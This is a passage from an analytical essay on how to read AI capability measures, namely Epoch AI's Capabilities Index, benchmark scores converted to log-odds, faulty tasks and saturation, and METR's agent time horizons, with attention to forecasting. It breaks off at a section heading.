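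Even a shared logistic shape doesn't show that capability is linear in the ECI. We can define strength as S = e^C and, for each benchmark, define H = e^D. The odds of a correct answer are then (S/H)^a. This is the original formula in different notation, so it fits every score just as well, but steady gains in C are now exponential growth in S. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay argued similarly that linear progress in the ECI and exponential improvement are the same thing in different units.

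However, strength has no usable doubling time, because its growth rate depends on the arbitrary unit of C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, which multiplies S by 1.7 each year. With the current anchors, the same progress is about 13 points a year and multiplies S by almost half a million. Benchmark slopes differ too much to fix the unit by setting a shared slope to 1. With a shared slope, that choice would mean that doubling a model's strength doubles its odds on every benchmark.

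### From GPT-4 to GPT-5 on two axes

In Epoch AI's published index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a gain of 24.2 points. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, according to METR's January 2026 figures, which predate its March correction. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 61, or about 5.9 doublings.

On ordinary axes, the ECI rises gently in a line, while the time horizon curves sharply upwards. On a logarithmic axis, the time horizon also becomes roughly a straight line. Lewis calls the two charts essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and the data support this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports an R² of 0.85 between capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4 ECI points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a similar figure, roughly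 5, for the time of the index's launch.

So one person can call AI progress linear and another can call it exponential without disagreeing about any model. The choice of axis is often deliberate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes logarithms of the time horizons to make progress approximately linear, so that all its measures can be tested for acceleration in the same way.

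The 19% rise in the ECI between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is arithmetically correct but meaningless, because it depends on where Epoch AI put the zero. Comparing it with historical growth rates is therefore misleading. Over the 2.4 years between the two releases, the published scores give logarithmic growth of about 0.07 a year, slower than the rate of 0.10 at which solar modules became cheaper. The original scores, 1.60 and 2.65, give 0.21 a year, about twice as fast as solar.

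The 5.9 doublings are meaningful for task length in minutes because zero minutes is a true zero. They don't establish that GPT-5 is 61 times as capable as GPT-4, which would require capability to be proportional to the time horizon.

### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Lewis argues that no available measure comes close to meeting that requirement. He distinguishes between what a test records, the trait behind the results and what people care about. These only need to be loosely related to support a claim that one model is better than another, but they need to be almost proportional to support a claim about how much better it is. If one person gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths but clearly not 50% better.

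Some human abilities meet the stricter requirement. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But in football, running speed is only loosely related to ability, and nobody has a unit for overall ability. Lewis thinks AI capability is like football ability. The value of a higher score also depends on the use. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be the only part that matters. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be extremely valuable even if it usually fails.

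Lewis points out that if minutes of time horizon measured capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models released a few months apart, would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. But any quantity that more than doubles in one step grows more in that step than in its whole previous history. This is also true of transistor counts, and nobody objects because the chart is only meant to show the number of transistors. Lewis's example is a good argument against equating minutes with capability, but not against charting minutes.

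Benchmark designers write tests that can distinguish current and near-future models, so the tests change as the models do. If progress slowed while new benchmarks responded to smaller and smaller differences in ability, the scores could look much like those from steady progress measured with benchmarks of constant sensitivity. The ECI's formula can separate the two cases, but only by assuming that all benchmarks share one shape. Lewis suggests that this could partly explain the apparent acceleration of 2024.

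Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has similarly challenged psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. His *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004) defines measurement as estimating the ratio between an amount of a quantitative attribute and a unit. By this definition, researchers would first need evidence that an ability is quantitative, meaning that differences in it have definite sizes. Psychometric models usually assume this, and a good fit to test scores doesn't prove it, because an exponential version of the same model can fit equally well.

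Lewis also describes a paradox that Michell raised. If test questions were perfect, each would have a sharp threshold, and everyone above it would answer correctly while everyone below it would fail. The results would show that someone who passes the ten easiest questions is better than someone who passes only nine, but not by how much. The spacing in an item response model comes entirely from inconsistent answers, so it would disappear if the questions became perfect. It seems strange for a real interval scale to vanish as measurement improves. Lewis's partial reply is that perfectly sharp questions are less informative, because each gives only a yes or no, while a gradual curve also gives a probability of success. This reply works only if the inconsistency comes from ability itself and not from noise in the test.

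### The case for treating the ECI as linear

Epoch AI agrees that absolute ECI values are meaningless and claims only that differences are comparable. According to its *FAQ*, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the ECI. On this view, the absolute value of a slope has no meaning, but a change in slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

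If the logistic curves are right, equal ECI differences correspond to equal improvements in log-odds on a given benchmark. A ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds on ARC-AGI by e^2.1, or about 8, whether the model starts from 100 or 140. On WeirdML, the same gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

Dates and training compute, which Epoch AI didn't use to estimate the scores, also provide evidence about the scale. The best models' scores rose roughly linearly over time, and scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A badly distorted scale would probably not produce such simple relationships with both. But these relationships don't identify one correct scale, because replacing C with S turns the straight line against log compute into an equally simple power law.

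The word "impressive" has less support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had been less impressed by the later step. The paper suggests that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis argues that the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions and was never likely to match people's impressions.

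The history of temperature measurement gives some reason for optimism. Early thermometers used mercury or alcohol, which disagreed because neither liquid expands evenly, and scientists had no correct thermometer to check them against. Lewis, citing Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, recounts how scientists improved the theory and the instruments together until the temperature scale no longer depended on a particular liquid. The ECI might be at a similar early stage. Researchers can also test a model thousands of times without fatigue affecting the results, which psychologists can't do with people.

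Lewis doubts that AI measurement will follow the same path soon. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas the ECI and the time horizon have entirely different shapes. Thermometer makers could also check their instruments against freezing and boiling points, while the ECI's fixed points are just two models that Epoch AI selected. The analogy shows that a measure can start without a theory and later become a proper scale, but it gives little reason to treat the ECI as one already.

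### Forecasting a scale in its own terms

A forecaster may not need to settle any of this. Predicting the ECI of the best model in 2028 requires the index to behave regularly, which it can do without measuring capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) advises against extending trend lines on benchmarks that lack natural units. A reader replied that straight lines might still tend to stay straight, even if someone had warped the axis to make the past data fit a line, and asked for a counterexample.

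There is little direct evidence, but it is mildly favourable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line to the ECI-style scores available in September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. The test was demanding because the chosen cutoff fell just before companies introduced models trained to reason at length. But it was a single test over one year, whereas Farmer and Lafond's study included thousands of forecasts.

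Forecasting a scale in its own terms still requires choosing an axis. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon rose by 210 minutes in 29 months. A straight line on an ordinary axis adds another 210 minutes by early 2028, reaching about 7 hours. A straight line on a logarithmic axis multiplies the horizon by 61 again, reaching about 218 hours. Both lines pass through the same two points, and measurement theory gives no reason to prefer either, but later results do. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, already well above the 7 hours that the ordinary axis predicts for two years later.

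Lewis objects that few people want to know the future ECI for its own sake. Forecasters typically pick a threshold, such as a one-month time horizon, and treat reaching it as the point when AI transforms the economy. The measure may reach the threshold on schedule, but the trend can't support the separate assumption that the economy will transform at that point. A forecast of the transformation therefore has to add the uncertainty about the threshold to the uncertainty in the forecast of the measure.

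A forecast of the ECI also needs to be worded so that it can still be judged if the scale changes. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can shift old scores, and says it may revise the anchors. A prediction that the best model will reach 170 could then become impossible to judge. A prediction that the best model will be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes the same level and doesn't depend on the anchors.

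ECI can be compared with historical technologies in a limited way. Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's volatility. If a forecaster applies their random walk to ECI points without taking logarithms, changing the unit multiplies the error and the volatility by the same factor, and moving the zero point changes neither. For example, a drift of 10 points a year and an invented volatility of 4 become 0.42 and 0.168 on the original scale, but their ratio remains 2.5. The comparison therefore passes the test for an interval scale. It still assumes that ECI points behave over time as the logarithm of cost did for past technologies, which only a longer record of ECI forecasts could confirm.

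## Reading a percentage benchmark

A score on a single benchmark is easier to interpret than the ECI because it has a true zero, so 40% is twice 20%. But a score of 40% can double only once. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, contrast benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%, with the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents, which can keep growing. Models already score 100% on MNIST, a well-known test of reading handwritten digits. Growth in any benchmark score therefore slows eventually, even if the systems taking the test improve as fast as ever.

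### Why scores follow an S-curve

Suppose two benchmarks each have 100 tasks, graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 9. One has tasks at all nine levels, and the other has tasks at only three. An AI system solves every task at or below its own level and none above it, and it improves by one level a year. The table shows its score on each benchmark.

| Year and ability level | Wide benchmark: tasks at this level | Wide benchmark: score | Narrow benchmark: tasks at this level | Narrow benchmark: score |
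|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 12 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 18 | 38% | 25 | 25% |
| 5 | 24 | 62% | 50 | 75% |
| 6 | 18 | 80% | 25 | 100% |
| 7 | 12 | 92% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 98% | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

On the wide benchmark, the yearly gain grows from 2 points to 24 and then shrinks back to 2, even though the system improves by one level every year. The gains are largest near 50% because most tasks are of medium difficulty. A curve that starts to flatten near 50% is therefore not evidence that AI progress is slowing. The narrow benchmark goes from 0% to 100% in three years and can't measure any improvement after that.

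With many levels, the steps become a smooth curve. If the difficulties follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with centre D and spread w, the curve matches the ECI's formula, with D as the benchmark's difficulty and 1/w as its slope. If ability rises by v a year, the log-odds of the score rise by v/w a year, and the score takes 4.39 × w/v years to go from 10% to 90%. Doubling the spread of difficulties halves the steepness and doubles the benchmark's useful life. With the slopes from the previous section and ECI progress of 13 points a year, ARC-AGI would take about 1.6 years to go from 10% to 90%, and WeirdML about 4.2 years.

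Real systems sometimes fail easy tasks and solve hard ones, which stretches the curve further. If both the difficulties and this randomness follow normal distributions, the squares of their spreads add, so spreads of 3 and 4 levels act like a single spread of 5.

The S-shape depends on tasks clustering around a middle difficulty. Tasks spread evenly across difficulty levels would produce a straight line that stops at 100%, and two separate clusters would produce two rises with a plateau between them. A pause at 60% may only mean that the benchmark has few tasks at the next level of difficulty.

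### Converting a score to log-odds

Since steady progress produces a straight line in log-odds under the logistic model, a forecaster can convert the scores and look for a bend there. The conversion needs two corrections, one for the floor and one for the ceiling. If p is the score, g the score from pure guessing and c the highest score that a perfect system could get, then:

corrected log-odds = ln((p − g) / (c − p))

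If g is 25%, as on a four-option test, a rise in score from 40% to 70% means that the share of questions the system answers correctly without guessing rose from 20% to 60%. The corrected log-odds increase by 1.79, compared with 1.25 for the raw scores, so ignoring the floor makes early progress look slower than it was. The floor is practically zero on some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions (Epoch AI, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025).

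The ceiling, c, is harder to find because it depends on how many tasks are faulty. An error in c matters much more at high scores than at low ones. A rise from 5% to 10% is a log-odds gain of 0.75 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.79 if it is 62%. A rise from 40% to 55% is a gain of 0.61 with the higher ceiling and 1.46 with the lower one.

### ARC-AGI-2 from February to November 2026

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Guessing a whole grid correctly is very unlikely, so the floor is close to zero. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two people solved each task, so the ceiling should be near 100%.

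One system scored 84.6% on 12 February 2026. The three later scores in the table come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The last column repeats the calculation with a hypothetical ceiling of 97%.

| Date (2026) | Score | Points gained per month | Log-odds | Log-odds gained per month | Same, with a 97% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 84.6% | – | 1.70 | – | – |
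| 9 July | 92.5% | 1.6 | 2.51 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 2 September | 95.0% | 1.4 | 2.94 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 17 November | 95.8% | 0.3 | 3.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

From February to September, progress slowed slightly in percentage points but sped up in log-odds, so the same three scores could be used to argue that progress was slowing or speeding up. Log-odds are the better scale if scores follow an S-curve. By November, however, the monthly gain in log-odds had fallen to less than half its initial value, although it would be about the same as at the start if the highest achievable score were 97%.

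The scores are also too coarse to support either interpretation. They match what a 120-task test would produce, with 111 correct answers in July, 114 in September and 115 in November. If the September system had solved one fewer task, the log-odds gain since July would have been 0.15 a month, and progress would have appeared to slow slightly instead of speeding up.

The scores also come from different systems. The July and September scores belong to successive families of OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and the February score predates both. Including ARC Prize's 9 June score of 89.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changes the rates again, splitting the first period into a gain of 0.11 a month up to June and 0.41 a month from June to July. At most, these scores suggest that ARC-AGI-2 gives no clear sign of a slowdown before September and very little information after it.

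### Faulty tasks and false ceilings

A benchmark's answer key may be wrong, a question may have two readings, or the grading software may reject a correct answer. The score of a system that has mastered the subject then levels off below 100%, and on a chart this looks just like a limit on the system's ability.

Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate rose sharply after its release, when Epoch AI estimated that 7% of problems were faulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, followed on 12 June. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of problems, and it corrected 135 of them and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit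 fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch AI's summary that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Faulty problems that limit the achievable score can therefore distort a trend without much affecting which model looks best.

The correction also changes how to read Epoch AI's October analysis of how much of FrontierMath existing models could solve. In Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, at least one model had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited attempts would raise this to no more than 70%. Allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. But if a third of the problems were unanswerable, a perfect system would have scored only about 67%, and the models may already have been close to solving every solvable problem. This is uncertain because a model can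 get credit on a faulty problem by making the same mistake as the problem's author.

Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% there, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. With a ceiling of 100%, that is a log-odds of −0.49, a little below the midpoint of the curve. If all 19 problems were unanswerable, the ceiling was 62% and the log-odds were +0.46. The true value is probably in between, because a model could still have gotten credit for some of the flawed problems.

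SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, has a similar problem. Some of the tests used to grade repairs reject ones that work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct repair could pass the flawed tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

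OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, which pushes scores up. A model that has memorized the published fix may pass even a flawed test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified as an example of a plateau that can come from the evaluation itself rather than from a limit on capability.

Readers can sometimes suspect a false ceiling from the scores alone. ARC Prize lists ten systems with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the older version of its puzzles. The systems come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and are dated June to November 2026. Over the same period, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 89.2% to 95.8%, so the systems were still improving at similar puzzles. One or two ARC-AGI-1 tasks may be faulty or ambiguous, or just unusually hard. Checking those tasks by hand would show which explanation is right, but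 fitting a curve to the scores would not.

### Where the conversion fails

FrontierMath Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch AI scores models on the other 41. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6%, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, so one more correct answer would bring it to 100%.

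| Correct out of 41 | Score | Log-odds | Log-odds after adding half a task to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 92.7% | 2.54 | 2.40 |
| 39 | 95.1% | 2.97 | 2.76 |
| 40 | 97.6% | 3.69 | 3.30 |
| 41 | 100% | infinite | 4.42 |

Each extra correct answer adds the same 2.4 percentage points, but it raises the log-odds by a growing amount, and the last one makes them infinite. The final column uses a common correction, which adds half a success and half a failure before taking the logarithm. This keeps the result finite, but the size of the last step then depends on the amount added. Adding one success and one failure instead would give a perfect score log-odds of 3.74.

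Even rounding matters when a score is this close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%, which converts to 3.89 in log-odds. The difference from 3.69 equals more than a month of progress on ARC-AGI-2 at its July rate.

Log-odds estimates are imprecise near the ceiling because their precision depends mostly on the number of wrong answers, and there are hardly any. The standard error of the log-odds is approximately the square root of (1/correct + 1/wrong). On a 41-question test, it is 0.31 with 20 wrong answers and 1.01 with one. A standard 95% interval for a score of 40 out of 41 runs from 87% to 99.9%, or from about 1.9 to 7.4 in log-odds. Even a perfect score would be consistent with a true success rate of 91%.

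Tier 4 scores were noisy even when they were lower. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that both scored 13% but did not solve all the same problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that it didn't, a difference that Epoch AI did not find statistically significant. Small corrections to the test also change scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models' results changed in January 2026 after Epoch AI found faults in two problems.

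With so few problems, reporting the number of mistakes is safer than calculating a slope from them. A forecaster can follow log-odds while a benchmark still produces perhaps ten or more failures, and then move to a harder one.

### How long benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and measured how well each still separated the best models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. They defined a saturation index as e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied. They counted 29 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

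Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those older than five years, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, which makes sense because they can detect smaller differences. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

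The exact count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of tasks in that calculation with its square root to keep huge tests from dominating. When the full number was used instead, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little.

In November 2026, the five best ARC-AGI-2 scores on ARC Prize's list ranged from 93.8% to 95.8%. If the test has 120 tasks, the saturation index is 0.96 (very high) when calculated with the square root of the number of tasks, but 0.61 (moderate) with the full number.

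The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models tied at 20% would therefore count as saturated, even though a new kind of model could raise the scores again. Akhtar and colleagues call such a tie stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. The study compares benchmarks of different ages at one point in time rather than following each from launch to saturation, so it doesn't provide a distribution of benchmark lifetimes.

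Some benchmarks now have very short lifetimes. On ARC-AGI-3, a later set of interactive puzzles, ARC Prize lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September, 55 days later. Part of the jump came from the test setup. According to ARC Prize's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Neither score fits a gradual climb, and anyone who waited for three or four points on the curve would have had almost no time left to make a forecast.

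### Forecasting a score

In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI also tested whether its own forecast was plausible. It had projected that the best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. The record for a single run at the time was 29%. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and counted those the model solved at least once. The share solved rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, with the gain falling from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last.

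Adding all the other models brought the share to 57%. Epoch AI argued that new models could get most of the way to 70% just by becoming reliable on problems that some model had already solved. This is useful evidence because it is based on results for individual tasks instead of an extended trend line. The method works only where models can't score by guessing, since repeated guesses would otherwise eventually solve every problem.

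The ceiling was the weak part of the forecast. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on these tiers, and then the correction of 12 June changed the test less than three weeks before the forecast period ended. If a third of the old problems were unanswerable, 70% was slightly above the highest score a perfect system could be expected to get, but it was much easier to reach on the corrected version. Whether the forecast was right could therefore depend on the version used. A forecast of a benchmark score needs to specify the version, the software and the number of attempts allowed.

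### Which historical record applies

The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured come from costs, which can keep falling by the same percentage without reaching a floor. Applied directly to a benchmark, these errors produce impossible scores. If a forecaster predicts a score of 90% and allows a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the range runs from 60% to 135%. If the error is instead 0.8 in log-odds, the range runs from 80% to 95%, but the cost data can't show whether 0.8 is realistic.

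A closer historical match is adoption, such as the share of households that own a washing machine. It also runs from 0% to a ceiling, and a similar process may explain its shape. Each household buys a machine once the price falls below the most it will pay. If most households have similar limits and a few have very high or low ones, a steadily falling price produces an S-curve, just as steadily rising ability does on a benchmark. As with a benchmark score, a flattening adoption share need not mean slower technical progress, as Woo and Magee's 18 products suggest.

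Adoption can also level off below 100%, because some households will never want the product. To estimate a relevant base rate, researchers could take many products at an early stage, extrapolate their log-odds, and record how far the later shares departed from the forecast. The sample would have to include products that stalled at 20%, since published adoption curves probably favour successful ones.

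The errors would also need a different unit of time, because a product can take decades to spread, while some benchmarks go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% within months. One way to compare them is to express the length of each forecast as a fraction of the time a series takes to go from 10% to 90%. Even then, AI benchmarks differ from household adoption in that developers can train their systems specifically for a test that has become important, which may steepen its curve.

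## Reading an agent time horizon

A time horizon avoids the ceiling of a benchmark score by converting test results into minutes, which can keep doubling. But the number of minutes depends on the particular tasks, group of people and fitted curve used.

### From test results to minutes

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 66 of them were single steps that took a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. Most of the others took between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

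Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, not two and a half. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a pass or a failure. For each agent, METR fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

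Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^b.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 on the short tasks to 1 to 4 on the long ones, a factor of 16, while task length grows by the same factor. The slope is therefore 1, and the odds are even at one hour, which is the agent's horizon. METR fits the same kind of curve to all the tasks at once, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

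The table compares this agent with a successor that has twice the odds of success on every task.

| Task length | First agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 11% |

The successor's horizon is two hours, twice the first agent's, although its success rate is at most 17 percentage points higher at any task length.

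### What the minutes measure

The minutes in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. People who already know the code work much faster. When METR tested agents on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. A task that takes a contractor an hour could therefore take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes. The agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times.

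If timing a different group of people multiplied every task length by the same factor, all the horizons would change but their doubling time would not. The doubling time would change if the factor depended on task length, which is probably what happened with SWE-bench Verified. Its time labels estimate how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. They understate contractors' times most on the easiest tasks, which makes early models' horizons too short. With these labels, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

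People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR estimated task lengths using only the times from successful attempts. METR (2026) acknowledges in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that treating a failed attempt as evidence of a longer task would have increased those estimates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects more broadly that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers.

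The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, and an agent's chance on any one task may be far from even. According to METR, GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI. About even odds is a reasonable forecast for GPT-5 on a two-hour task if only the length is known, but seeing it try a similar task allows a much better forecast.

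### Where the exponential comes from

METR chose tasks whose lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many take one to two hours as take two to four. The range from one second to 30 hours contains 16.7 doublings, so if the spread were perfectly even, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks an agent passes. The table shows this for an agent that passes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. The last column shows the same agent on an invented suite whose task lengths are spread evenly in hours.

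| Horizon | Score, lengths even in logarithms | Score, lengths even in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 7% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 95% | 53% |

On a task suite like METR's, steady gains in score produce exponential gains in time horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the exponential trend almost a tautology. Its author estimated horizons from each model's overall accuracy alone, assuming the same slope for every model, and got roughly the same trend as METR. A reader added that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon but scored only about five points more (75% against 70%).

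METR staff replied in the comments. One had replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still found exponential growth, which he attributed to the spread of task lengths and the roughly linear improvement in raw scores. Another pointed out that METR had designed only the wide range of lengths. METR found empirically that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer and that a logistic curve describes this well, and either finding could have turned out otherwise. A calculator, for example, multiplies long numbers as reliably as short ones, even though the long ones take people more time, so it has no meaningful time horizon on multiplication.

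The staff's argument is stronger. The spacing of the tasks affects the raw score, but the same agent has the same horizon on both of the table's suites. The growth over time is also a finding, because raw scores could have stalled. The critic is right that the horizon adds little to the raw score for ranking models. It does add the unit, which depends on the link between human time and success.

The link between task length and success is weaker without the very short tasks. Across the original suite, task length explained 83% of the variation in average success (R² = 0.83). A commenter who removed the tasks that take only a few seconds got an R² of 0.51, although success still fell by about 7 or 8 percentage points per doubling of length. The drop in R² is partly a mathematical consequence of the narrower range of task lengths. As a METR researcher noted, if every task took 47 minutes, length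 could explain none of the variation.

### Changing the tasks

The horizon depends on which tasks represent each length. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the suite to 228. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Over two years, the horizon would grow 21-fold at the earlier rate and 48-fold at the revised one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a fixed rule for selecting tasks.

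Multiplying human time by the same factor may also not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did.

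They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the points nearly matched METR's logarithmic chart after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track ability on an interval scale, like the ECI's, at least as well as it tracks minutes. If so, the straight line would be more useful for extrapolation, though its values in minutes would be less literal.

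### Reliability and the fitted curve

A 50% failure rate is too high for most practical uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/b). In the worked example, where b is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has an unusually shallow slope of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, even though its 50% horizon is about 12 hours.

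The 80% and 50% horizons come from the same curve, which has two adjustable numbers and has to fit the easy and hard tasks together, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Better results on easy tasks can lower the 50% horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The unexpected failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint to the right.

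METR's March 2026 correction fixed a similar problem. The earlier software included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table shows how much other reasonable choices would change the corrected figure for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
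| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, also adjusted | 5 h 20 min |

Restricting the analysis to private tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 because the model did very well on four public research tasks that Opus 4.5 had often failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the estimate dropped mainly because it is sensitive to a few tasks. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is very uncertain because it requires adding artificial errors to the data and extrapolating back to data with no errors.

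All these estimates are within METR's confidence interval, and most of the alternatives lower the figure. The highest and lowest differ by 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A forecaster can usually tolerate a difference of that size in a single figure. A choice that lowers only the newest models' estimates is more serious, because it also flattens the trend.

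### The 16-hour limit

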